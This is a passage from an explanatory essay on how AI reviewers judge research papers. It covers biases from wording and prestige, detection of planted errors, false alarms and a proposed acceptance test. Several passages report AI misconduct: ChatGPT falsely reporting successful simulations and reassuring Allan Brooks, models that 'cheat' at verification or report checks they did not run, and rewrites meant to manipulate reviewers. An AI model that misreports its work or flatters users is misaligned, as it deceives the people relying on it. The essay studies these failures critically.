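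The study also suggests that a higher score after a rewrite may not be due to the rewrite. Papers that an AI reviewer first scored between 1 and 3 tended to score higher after rewriting, and those first scored between 8 and 10 tended to score lower. When a rewrite gave the evidence more emphasis, the low scorers gained 1.05 points on average and the high scorers lost 0.19. Low scorers tended to gain even from rewrites meant to make them less impressive. Li and colleagues note that this may partly be *regression to the mean*, because an unusually low score often reflects some bad luck, which is unlikely to recur in the next review. Most manuscripts got only one review from each model under each set of instructions, so the study can't fully separate the effects of luck and wording. If the plumber gets a 3, has a chatbot rewrite his paper and then gets a 5, he should get several more reviews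 of the original before concluding that the rewrite helped.

### Automatic rewriting

Rewriting tools usually change many features at once. Baumann and colleagues had two models rewrite 60 ICLR papers under four sets of instructions, and had three AI reviewers score the results. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across the 24 combinations of model, instructions and reviewer, without any new experiments. A rewrite cost about 25 cents.

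The 0.45 reflects more than style. Some rewrites added interpretations that the papers' results did not support, and one of the four sets of instructions told the rewriter to try to manipulate the reviewer. The rewrites also contained more hedging and more emphatic words, although hedging lowered scores when Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed it separately. Because the rewrites changed so many things at once, we can't tell which changes raised the scores.

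One defence of rewriting is that clearer papers deserve higher scores. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve readability, but reply that these rewrites had no human oversight and were tailored to the reviewer's preferences. An unsupported interpretation makes a paper worse, so a reviewer that rewards one is mistaken, however well it reads.

The size of the gain also depends on which model revises the paper. When Li, Wang and colleagues had each model strengthen all six features at once, Claude Opus 4.8's revisions raised scores by 0.38 points on average, and GPT-5.5's by only 0.03. Two authors with equally good papers could therefore get different scores because they used different assistants.

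AI reviewers may also favour papers that a language model wrote from scratch. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with AI-written papers on the same topics. To save time and money, the AI author predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. A reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 still scored the AI-written paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written paper higher in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference. The reviewer also repeatedly gave low scores to some human-written papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness, which the human judges considered valuable.

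The papers in each pair differed in content as well as style, so this was not a true paired test. The result is still worrying, because predicted results are not evidence. If the plumber types up leaks he counted himself and someone else asks a chatbot to make up the results of a pipe survey, a reviewer with this bias might prefer the chatbot's survey.

### Names and institutions

A tester can also keep the paper fixed and change only the author information given to the reviewer. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. It attached invented authors from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and tested nine models: Ministral 8B, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, two DeepSeek R1 models, QwQ 32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and GPT-4o Mini.

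All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, but most pairs of scores were equal. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. For rejected papers, it gave the author from the highly ranked university a higher score in 26.9% of comparisons and a lower one in 7.6%, with ties in the rest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 4.0% and 0.9%. One of Gemini's reviews listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might mean limited resources.

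A small preference can leave a whole-number score unchanged, so the study also calculated *soft ratings*. A model assigns a probability to each possible score before it prints one, and the soft rating is the average of those scores, weighted by probability. If a model gives 60% to a score of 6 and 40% to a score of 7, its soft rating is 6.4. Listing a higher-ranked university might raise this to 6.42 without changing the printed 6. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B's printed scores favoured highly ranked universities in 4.3% of comparisons and lower-ranked ones in 1.5%. Its soft ratings did so in 68.6% and 26.6%, respectively. These percentages show a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one, because a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a whole point.

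An author's record had a clearer effect on the printed scores. This matters more to the plumber because he has no university. In at least 20% of comparisons, every model gave a higher score to an author with 100 papers in leading venues than to one with none, and the reverse was rare. Most models also favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. The effects of male and female names were smaller and differed between models.

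Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from a single model, GPT-4o-mini. They used ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, 40 invented names and four real American universities. Naming a less prestigious university lowered the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as referee. It also raised the rate of rejection recommendations from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference. When the model acted as referee, the penalty in both scores and rejections was larger for women than for men. All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker or unpublished work.

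Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no bias based on affiliation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large each reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 papers three times, once with no author details, once with prestigious institutions, and once with invented institutions with modest-sounding names. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The affiliations also did not change how many planted errors the models found.

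However, these two reviewers' scores barely varied with quality. When they read the text without figures or author details, they gave average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 to every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 and clearly rejected. A reviewer that scores good and bad papers almost alike has little opportunity to show favouritism, so Alharbi's result is weak evidence that AI reviewers treat unknown authors fairly.

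Howell and colleagues argue that prestige can't be informative in such a test because the manuscripts are identical. But if a model is given only one version and isn't told about the others, the author's record may still be weak evidence about data the model can't check. The model should use that evidence only to set its starting odds, not to score the argument.

Removing the author's details first is the simplest safeguard, and Howell and colleagues point out that it is easier with a model than with human referees. But GPT-4o-mini at first still identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, probably because its training data included earlier versions or news coverage. It stopped only after the team altered the titles and abstracts. When anonymity fails, only the plumber's better-known competitors benefit, because a model won't recognise him.

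### Actual typos

These studies changed wording and names but not spelling. No 2026 study appears to have been designed to measure how ordinary typos affect an AI reviewer's verdict on a research paper. Dycke and Gurevych inserted spelling errors into papers, but their test was mainly about broken reasoning. Baumann and colleagues mention an attack that raised review scores by swapping characters or words in carefully chosen places, but this reveals little about the effect of accidental mistakes.

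The closest evidence on spelling is mixed and comes from AI systems that mark exams. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added spelling errors to test answers and found very small or negligible changes in the average score until about 30% of the characters were wrong. If "corrosion" appears 60 times in a manuscript of 30,000 characters, the plumber's missing r affects only 0.2% of them. But in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), typos in students' answers measurably reduced a grader's performance. That could mean lower marks for bad spellers or less accurate marks for everyone who made typos. These results may not carry over to AI reviewers, because an exam answer is much shorter than a paper and the marker usually knows what a right answer looks like.

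Typos can also interfere with tests for other biases. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation made AI judges, especially the less robust ones, appear more biased than they did on clean text. The typos came from simple rules rather than real writers. Still, anyone who uses a misspelled manuscript to test whether a reviewer is biased against unknown authors should repeat the test with the spelling corrected.

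There is better evidence on slips in numbers, like the plumber's 84 and 48. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) changed one or five numbers in the text of each of 60 recent research papers, so that the new values contradicted the rest of the paper, and had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 review the results. One wrong number had almost no effect on the score. With five, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, yet scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, this drop was smaller than the typical difference in score between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

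When Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table, Opus lowered its score by only about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all. Because the scores hardly changed when all the evidence was gone, their stability when a number is wrong doesn't show that the reviewers judged the error harmless.

There is even less evidence about outsiders. The tests on research papers used work from AI conferences, *PNAS* or arXiv, most of it by professionals. An outsider's manuscript may combine misspellings, odd notation, no affiliation and an unconventional claim. These could reinforce one another, which a test of one feature would miss. A useful experiment would take outsiders' manuscripts whose claims experts have already established as right or wrong, correct only the spelling, and compare repeated reviews of both versions. It should include both right and wrong claims, because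 a reviewer that rejects everything would show no effect of spelling.

### The cautious outsider and the confident one

Suppose two plumbers count leaks and report the same table of results. One writes that homes with the additive "appeared to have" more leaks, that the additive "may" be responsible, and that he hopes somebody will check. The other writes that his survey proves the additive destroys pipes. The tests suggest that an AI reviewer will often score the second paper higher, even though only the first describes the table accurately.

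This is roughly the opposite of what human experts look for, since many of the warning signs in Baez's list are forms of boasting. These experiments show that an AI reviewer may penalise ordinary modesty. The confident rewrites were much milder than the boasting on Baez's list, so they don't show whether an AI reviewer would reward open boasting.

Nobody has measured whether hedging is more common in right claims or in wrong ones. If 60% of outsiders with right claims hedge heavily and only 30% of those with wrong claims do, heavy hedging has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should double the odds that a claim is right. A reviewer that marks a claim down for hedging would then be lowering the odds when it should raise them. The figures could also be the other way round, since some people hedge because their evidence is weak. Without real figures, the reviewer has no good reason to let hedging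 affect the odds.

Asking a second AI reviewer may not help the cautious plumber much. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. If one model scores his caution too low, another is likely to do the same. Three agreeing AI reviews are therefore weaker evidence than three agreeing reviews from people who judged independently.

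The reviewer should first restate each paper's claim in neutral words, such as: "The author counted more leaks in homes with the additive and believes that the additive caused them." It can then compare the evidence with that sentence. If both plumbers' papers lead to the same neutral statement, they should get the same marks for evidence. The confident plumber should also get a warning that a survey like his cannot prove the cause. Advising the cautious plumber to write more boldly would make his paper less accurate. None of these studies tested whether restating claims this way makes scores more even, but a paired test would be an easy way to check.

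### When clarity is a fair criterion

An AI reviewer shouldn't ignore presentation altogether. Unclear writing can prevent it from checking a claim, as Deolalikar's vague "parameter" and the plumber's two figures for the number of homes did. In such cases, the reviewer is right to withhold approval until the author explains.

A practical test is to give the two versions of a paper to separate copies of the model and ask each to summarize the claim, the method and the results. If the summaries match, the difference in wording hasn't obscured the content, and the scores for soundness and evidence should match too. If one summary is missing a step or gives two possible meanings, the reviewer can name the passage responsible. For example, a missing "not" would change the summary, while a missing r in "corrosion" would not.

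How much clarity should count also depends on who the review is for. A badly written paper takes a journal's readers longer to understand, so an editor can fairly ask for a rewrite or prefer the clearer of two equally sound papers. ICLR scores presentation separately from soundness, which lets a reviewer mark down the writing without casting doubt on the result. When the plumber asks whether the additive ruins pipes, the reviewer should ignore how well he writes unless the writing makes it impossible to work out what he did.

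## Testing whether an AI reviewer finds the errors that matter

An AI reviewer that overlooks every error will also overlook typos, so it can treat bad spellers fairly and still be useless. A tester therefore has to add flaws to the argument as well as typos, and check whether the reviewer notices the flaws.

### Damaged reasoning and harmless edits

Dycke and Gurevych made this comparison with 133 papers from leading conferences on AI and language processing. They defined a paper as sound if its results support its conclusions and its conclusions support its findings. They used GPT-4o-mini to break one of these links at a time and rewrite the affected passages so that the paper still read smoothly. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause or dropped a condition from a claim. Others added a result that the experiments hadn't produced, or weakened a result without changing the conclusion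 drawn from it. This produced 391 damaged versions.

They also made 540 harmless versions by switching sentences between active and passive voice, changing American spelling to British, disturbing the layout, or putting minor spelling and grammar mistakes into a fifth of the paragraphs. The two kinds of edit changed similar amounts of text.

Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers. Most were general language models given a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Two had extra training on past peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review with the same system's review of the original paper, measuring changes in the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

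On all three measures, none of the twelve reacted significantly more to damaged reasoning than to harmless edits. Dycke and Gurevych also ranked the systems by the size of the gap between the two reactions:

z = |average change after damage − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits

The highest z, averaged over the three measures, was 0.13, and GPT-4.1's was 0.08. To check that their method could detect a good reviewer, they simulated one by adding a comment about the planted fault to an existing review and lowering the review's score. The simulated reviewer's z was 1.70.

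The harmless edits had average effects near zero for most systems, so spelling mistakes did not consistently lower the scores. But the effects varied widely between papers. Depending on the system, the reviews before and after a harmless edit shared only 27% to 57% of their points. Dycke and Gurevych had set the general models to vary as little as possible between runs, so a trivial edit can probably change what a reviewer complains about, though not in a predictable direction.

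Some of the edits did only mild damage. One changed a paper's claim from outperforming certain kinds of models to outperforming "all existing models". The author could simply withdraw the exaggeration, so a reviewer might reasonably lower the score very little. Human checkers also judged that about a tenth of the edits they sampled did not harm the paper's soundness. Neither point explains why the reviewers made no more comments about soundness when the reasoning was broken.

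### What newer models notice

Several tests in 2026 planted errors in papers and measured *recall*, the share of those errors that a reviewer reports. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. It gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

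| Model | One sentence: astrophysics | One sentence: machine learning | Detailed instructions: astrophysics | Detailed instructions: machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 64% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 44% | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 11% | 37% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini when both were given the same short request. Knowing that an AI reviewed a paper is therefore of little use unless we also know which model it was and what it was asked to check. The errors ranged from contradictions between the abstract and the body to typos, so these figures don't measure what share of the critical errors each model found.

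*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested errors closer to the kind of damage that Dycke and Gurevych studied, planting them in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best system used GPT-5.5 to read each paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, and it caught 71.6% of the errors. It found 83% of false claims, 85% of flaws in experiments and 70% of broken arguments, but only 47% of small mathematical slips such as a reversed sign. Newer models can therefore detect faulty reasoning.

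These tests counted whether a review mentioned an error, while Dycke and Gurevych measured how much the whole review changed. The Claude 5.5 models that Nguyen and Bagci tested did well on the first measure but badly on the second, since they usually quoted the planted wrong numbers but barely lowered their scores. Only about one in ten reviews of the clean papers quoted the same values by coincidence. A small penalty may be fair here, because the rest of each paper still gave or implied the true value, which makes the wrong number look like a copying slip. The small drop is harder to defend in the papers from which Nguyen and Bagci removed all the evidence.

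In a pilot, Nguyen and Bagci showed a model the clean and altered papers side by side, and it preferred the clean one in most pairs. Current models can often tell which version is better, but a single score doesn't reliably reflect the difference. Someone using an AI reviewer should read its list of errors, check whether the paper's conclusion depends on them, and treat the score as a rough summary at best.

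### Missing information and optional checks

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any system. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. No system's review raised the possibility that the researchers had left anything out.

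If the plumber never mentions the age of the pipes, his most serious error is also an omission, and the reviewer has nothing to quote. A list of questions fixed in advance would prompt the reviewer to look for omissions.

The reviewer also has to run the checks it can run. Zubeldia and colleagues let Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, download cited papers. In the astrophysics test it never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors. Their own system, Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47%. That advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned much of the literature. An outsider's sources are more likely to be unfamiliar, so a reviewer of such work should have to open them.

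Nguyen and Bagci found the same problem with agents that write papers. They planted up to six wrong numbers in each draft and offered Claude Sonnet a program that could recompute them. About three errors per draft remained, as many as without the program. When the program ran automatically after each edit, none remained.

The two older models that Alharbi tested found 12.1% of 145 planted errors, and a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper raised this to 22.2%. When the models saw the figures as well as the text, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores.

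### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial of AI reviewing on live submissions took place at AAAI-26. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built on GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Its reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

The system worked in stages, five of which examined the paper's story (the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports it), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code to check the experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it.

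To test the system, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors, one at a time, in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. A single reviewing prompt caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. Recall rose from 61% to 76% for correctness errors and from 52% to 75% for flaws in the experiments. These two categories better show how the system handles serious errors, because the overall figure counts presentation errors as much as faulty proofs.

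The system sometimes found a problem and then left it out of the final review. Its significance stage caught 53% of the planted errors about significance, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%. Anyone who tests an AI reviewer should therefore test the finished review, because authors don't see the intermediate notes.

Authors and members of the reviewing committee also rated reviews in a survey with 5,834 responses, marking their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones for accurately identifying technical errors, but 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 points worse for making technical errors.

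These differences may partly reflect who answered. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and an author whose paper has just been rejected may rate the human reviewers who rejected it more harshly. The preference for AI reviews was also stronger among authors than among committee members. Both groups gave opinions about accuracy, and nobody checked whether the errors the reviews identified were real.

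Committee members were more divided on whether the AI could replace them. About 47% said the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

### Errors that authors admitted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them from arXiv and explained what was wrong. Each model could list up to five problems per paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming the admitted error in 48% of the papers when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the LaTeX source.

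A model can raise its recall by complaining about everything, so a test also needs *precision*, the share of reported errors that are real:

recall = real errors reported / all real errors

precision = real errors reported / all errors reported

Zhang and Abernethy estimated that about 30% of the problems o3 reported were real, counting a problem as real only if two AI judges agreed. If that estimate is right, the rest were false or at least doubtful.

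The same model scored much worse on SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*). o3 had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. One reason is that it found none of the 27 errors that were duplicated images. SPOT also counts every complaint that is not on its list as false. Barkallah and colleagues note that some unlisted complaints in their similar test may be real errors that the papers' authors never noticed, so this method can overstate the number of false complaints.

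Newer results are far better, at least for proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55%) in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (90%).

The improvement since 2025 is smaller than a jump from 21% to 90% suggests. Jayaram and colleagues left out the image errors and used a grader that accepted equivalent descriptions of an error. o3 had already reached about 63% on SPOT's equation and proof errors when Son and colleagues gave it four attempts.

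The Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and removes duplicate and unfounded complaints at the end. Jayaram and colleagues explain why running a model repeatedly is a poor substitute. Suppose each run lists ten problems and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Ten runs would produce about 100 complaints, and a person would have to check them all to find the one that, on average, identifies the critical error.

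Even with this filtering, some complaints are wrong. Among authors who tried the tool and answered a survey, 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, called its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

### False alarms on sound papers

A tester also needs the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound papers in which the reviewer claims to find a critical error. Precision doesn't measure this, and the withdrawn and SPOT sets can't be used to measure it because all their papers had serious errors.

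Zubeldia and colleagues come close to measuring this. They had the systems review unaltered papers and checked the complaints with AI judges, computer algebra and code. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false. But among complaints about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An amateur whose proof uses unusual notation should therefore ask which step fails before accepting that he has made a mistake.

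Even when few complaints are false, many papers can receive one. If a reviewer makes seven complaints about each paper and each has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 30% of papers will receive at least one false complaint (1 − 0.95⁷). The harm depends on whether the reviewer treats the false complaint as a typo or as a reason to reject the paper.

The wording of the question also matters. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked models whether published articles contained "clear errors". The open model GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for 58% of the articles in the journal *Humanities* and 95% of those in *Sustainability*. Spot checks found that some of the alleged errors did not exist and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Since almost any paper contains a slip somewhere, the answer is weak evidence about whether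 the paper's conclusion holds. A better question is whether any error leaves the main claim without support, and if so, which one.

### Putting the important errors first

A reviewer who reports only real errors can still mislead people by giving those errors the wrong weight. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. But inflating minor issues was among the AI reviewers' most common faults. The study limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine, so part of the AI reviewers' advantage may come from having to choose which criticisms to make. Such a limit is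 easy to impose, and it might also have helped in Litvak's test, where GPT-5.5 caught the 71 errors but made 512 comments on ten papers.

Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, measured how much weight reviewers' concerns were given on 48 AI safety papers, half of them accepted. In Jin's coding, area chairs treated none of the concerns about the accepted papers as a reason to reject. Most of the AI reviewers marked 25% to 55% of their own concerns about those papers as decisive. One system running on Claude Opus was among the best at raising the same concerns as human reviewers on rejected papers, but it marked 49% of its concerns about accepted papers as decisive.

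Jin had to infer most of these labels from the wording of the reviews, and area chairs can overlook fatal problems, so the percentages are approximate. Adding twenty trivial remarks to a review also lowers the share of concerns marked decisive, which can hide poor judgement. Jin therefore suggests also examining a reviewer's few highest-ranked concerns separately, since people tend to act on those first.

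Nguyen and colleagues put their review system online and examined 283 comments that users had voted down. An AI judge classed 39% of them as false complaints and another 17% as nitpicks.

### An acceptance test

These experiments suggest a test that anyone could run before relying on an AI reviewer:

1. Collect papers that experts have checked and found sound, preferably too recent for the model to have seen in training. Include work by outsiders and some unconventional claims.
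2. Make a harmless version of each paper, with typos, odd notation and a wrong citation year. Make a critical version in which the main claim loses its support, for example by removing the control group. Change about the same amount of text in both, and have a person confirm that each edit does what it should.
3. Have fresh copies of the reviewer assess the original and both edited versions several times. Ask for a score, a ranked list of errors and a statement of whether any error is critical.
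4. Subtract the drop in score after harmless edits from the drop after critical edits. This gap should be large.
5. Record how often the reviewer claims a critical error in the sound papers and how often it ranks the planted critical error first.

The table shows made-up results for three AI reviewers with different habits. Scores are out of 10.

| | Indulgent | Pedantic | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
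| Drop after harmless edits | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Drop after critical edits | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Claims a critical error in damaged papers | 15% | 85% | 80% |
| Claims a critical error in sound papers | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| Ranks the planted critical error first | 10% | 25% | 70% |

The indulgent reviewer would do best on a test of spelling bias alone, because it hardly reacts to typos. If a benchmark measured only recall, the pedantic reviewer would come out ahead, even though it would also fail 60% of sound papers. Only the discerning reviewer has a large gap.

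We can use the same figures to work out how much to trust a favourable review. Suppose one in 100 papers like the plumber's is sound, and the reviewer finds no critical error in his. For the discerning reviewer, the likelihood ratio of that result is 0.92 divided by 0.20, or 4.6, which raises the chance that his paper is sound from 1% to about 4.4%. The pedantic reviewer's result would raise it to 2.6% and the indulgent one's to 1.1%. So even a good AI reviewer's approval is only a reason for the plumber to have someone else inspect the homes. If the discerning reviewer does claim a critical error, the odds that the paper is sound fall to a tenth of what they were before the review, but the plumber should still be able to check the error it names.

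A version with both typos and a critical error is worth adding, because outsiders' papers often contain both. If recall of the critical error falls from 80% to 60% when the typos are present, they are distracting the reviewer. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the severity of the other errors in a paper did not measurably affect whether a reviewer caught a given one. But all their altered papers contained four errors, so they couldn't tell whether the presence of other errors matters.

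The test needs a fair number of papers. If the reviewer raises a false alarm on four of 50 sound papers, the observed rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%. An AI judge may also be too generous in deciding that a review has found the planted error, so people should check a sample of its decisions. In Zhang and Abernethy's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that o3's reviews had identified the admitted error in 80% of the withdrawn papers. When o3 judged the same reviews, the figure was 50%.

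## Writing the verdict and the reply to the author

An AI reviewer can find the critical error in a paper and still bury it under a dozen spelling corrections. People who rated the AI reviews at AAAI-26 complained of something similar when they said the reviews overemphasised minor issues. A report is harder to misread if it has five parts in this order:

1. The claim, in its strongest fair form.
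2. The verdict, and how confident the reviewer is.
3. The errors that the conclusion depends on.
4. What would repair the claim, and what would refute it.
5. Surface errors, in a separate list that does not affect the verdict.

The claim comes first so that the author can check whether the reviewer has misread his notation or argument before he reads the criticism. For the plumber, it might read, "The additive makes copper pipes leak years earlier than they otherwise would." A weaker version, such as "additives may affect pipes", would be easier to defend but would misstate what he wrote.

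The verdict should say separately whether the manuscript establishes the claim and whether the claim is likely to be true. A critical error removes the argument's apparent support, so the claim is about as likely as it was before the reviewer read the argument, or slightly less likely, because true claims more often come with sound arguments. The reviewer should also say how sure it is that the error is real. It can be certain that a sum is wrong but much less sure about an error that depends on how it read an unusual symbol.

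For each serious error, the reviewer should quote the passage, name the conclusion that depends on it and give a check that the author can repeat. In the fourth part, the reviewer should tell the author what to do next, more specifically than "more research is needed". For example, the reviewer could ask the plumber for the list of all 84 homes with the age of their pipes, and warn him that his claim fails if homes with pipes of the same age leak equally often with and without the additive.

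The reviewer should still list surface errors, because the author has to correct them before publishing. The plumber's two figures for the number of homes stay in the third part, labelled "undetermined", until he explains them.

### What the reviewer has not checked

Authors tend to read silence as approval, so the report also needs to state what the reviewer did and didn't check. For the plumber's paper it might include these entries:

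| Status | Item | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | The percentages follow from the counts in the table | Already settled; the report shows the sums |
| Not checked | Whether the metallurgy paper supports the sentence that cites it | Reading the paper |
| Cannot be checked from this text | Whether he counted every leak | A second person's count in the same homes |

"Not checked" means the reviewer could have done the work but didn't. "Cannot be checked from this text" means the manuscript lacks something needed for the check, and the reviewer should name what is missing. Confusing the two is unfair to the author. If the reviewer never looked for the metallurgy paper but writes that the citation "cannot be verified", readers may think the author invented the paper. If it writes "not checked" beside the leak counts, which can't be checked from the text, the author may think a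 more diligent reviewer could have confirmed them.

An unchecked item should not change the odds. When a reviewer writes "checked", it should show the calculation or the program's output, because language models sometimes report checks they did not do.

### When an assistant praises a baseless theory

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next 21 days he talked with it for 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes his theory, chronoarithmics, in which numbers "emerge" over time. ChatGPT said that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments, and that its own simulations had done so.

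ChatGPT wrote real programs at first, but when these made little progress it reported success anyway. Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper, found that they mixed up the precise mathematical meanings of terms with their informal meanings. He added that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. If an assistant would give the same reassurance whether a theory was right or wrong, the reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1, and repeating it 50 times doesn't change the odds that the theory is right. ChatGPT also presented bad news as good, telling him that the security experts and government agencies he contacted hadn't replied because his findings were so serious.

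ChatGPT was as uncritical of Brooks's mathematics as it was of his spelling. According to Futurism, he once mistyped the name of his theory as "chromoarithmics", and ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment.

Brooks finally described the work to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. Gemini hadn't examined the mathematics, so it was only estimating how likely such a claim was before anyone checked it. That was enough to end his belief in the work, though a correct claim described in equally grand terms might have received the same answer. But when the newspaper asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 to continue excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation, both affirmed his breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had helped Brooks because his first message gave it the whole story, with no earlier agreement in the conversation. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton,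 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

Criticism can also imply praise. In *Using AI to evaluate white papers?*, a physics forum post, frankinstien describes giving a rejected paper on quantum entanglement to Gemma, a small Google model. Gemma listed six weaknesses, including missing derivations, an undefined extra dimension and no specific predictions, then called the paper an "intriguing theoretical framework" and a good starting point. A forum member replied that the paper was nonsense and that addressing the criticisms would only make it more plausible nonsense. Meanwhile, frankinstien had asked ChatGPT how to answer Gemma's objections.

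Gemma's list of weaknesses was mostly fair, but the review didn't indicate whether any of them was critical. Readers have no reason to believe a theory that makes no specific predictions and doesn't define its central quantity. A reviewer that lists such faults as "areas for development" lets the author assume that the idea itself is sound.

### How common the flattery is

The most detailed figures come from Brooks's conversation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran automated classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement, and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. These rates come from one conversation that went badly wrong, with a model from early 2025, so they don't show how often ChatGPT flatters people in general.

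The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations used a far more ordinary sample and found severe distortions of reality at a rate below one in a thousand. But most of those users weren't asking for a verdict on a theory, and the rate could be much higher among people who ask for one. Neither figure measures how often a model released in late 2026 would endorse a baseless paper. OpenAI evidently still saw a problem in October 2026, when it changed GPT-6 to reduce excessive flattery for free users and those on its cheapest plan. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same.

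A user can roughly test whether an assistant's praise depends on the evidence. The plumber could edit a copy of his paper so that leaks are equally common in homes with and without the additive, leave his conclusion unchanged, and submit it in a new conversation. If the assistant still calls the work promising, he has no reason to trust its praise for the real version.

### A reality check for authors

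The essay *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* offers people in Brooks's position a three-step test. The first step is to give the work to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation turned off. ChatGPT's memory is on by default, so a new chat may draw on old ones. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and shouldn't reveal whose work it is. The essay also warns against taking a critical answer back to the first assistant, which will probably explain it away.

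It includes a prompt that asks for a 200-word summary, an assessment of the work's validity and novelty, probabilities for several hypotheses about the work, and a closing email to the author. The summary and the probabilities fit the first two parts of a good report. But the prompt also asks whether the mathematics is correct throughout. Asking whether any error is critical would be more useful.

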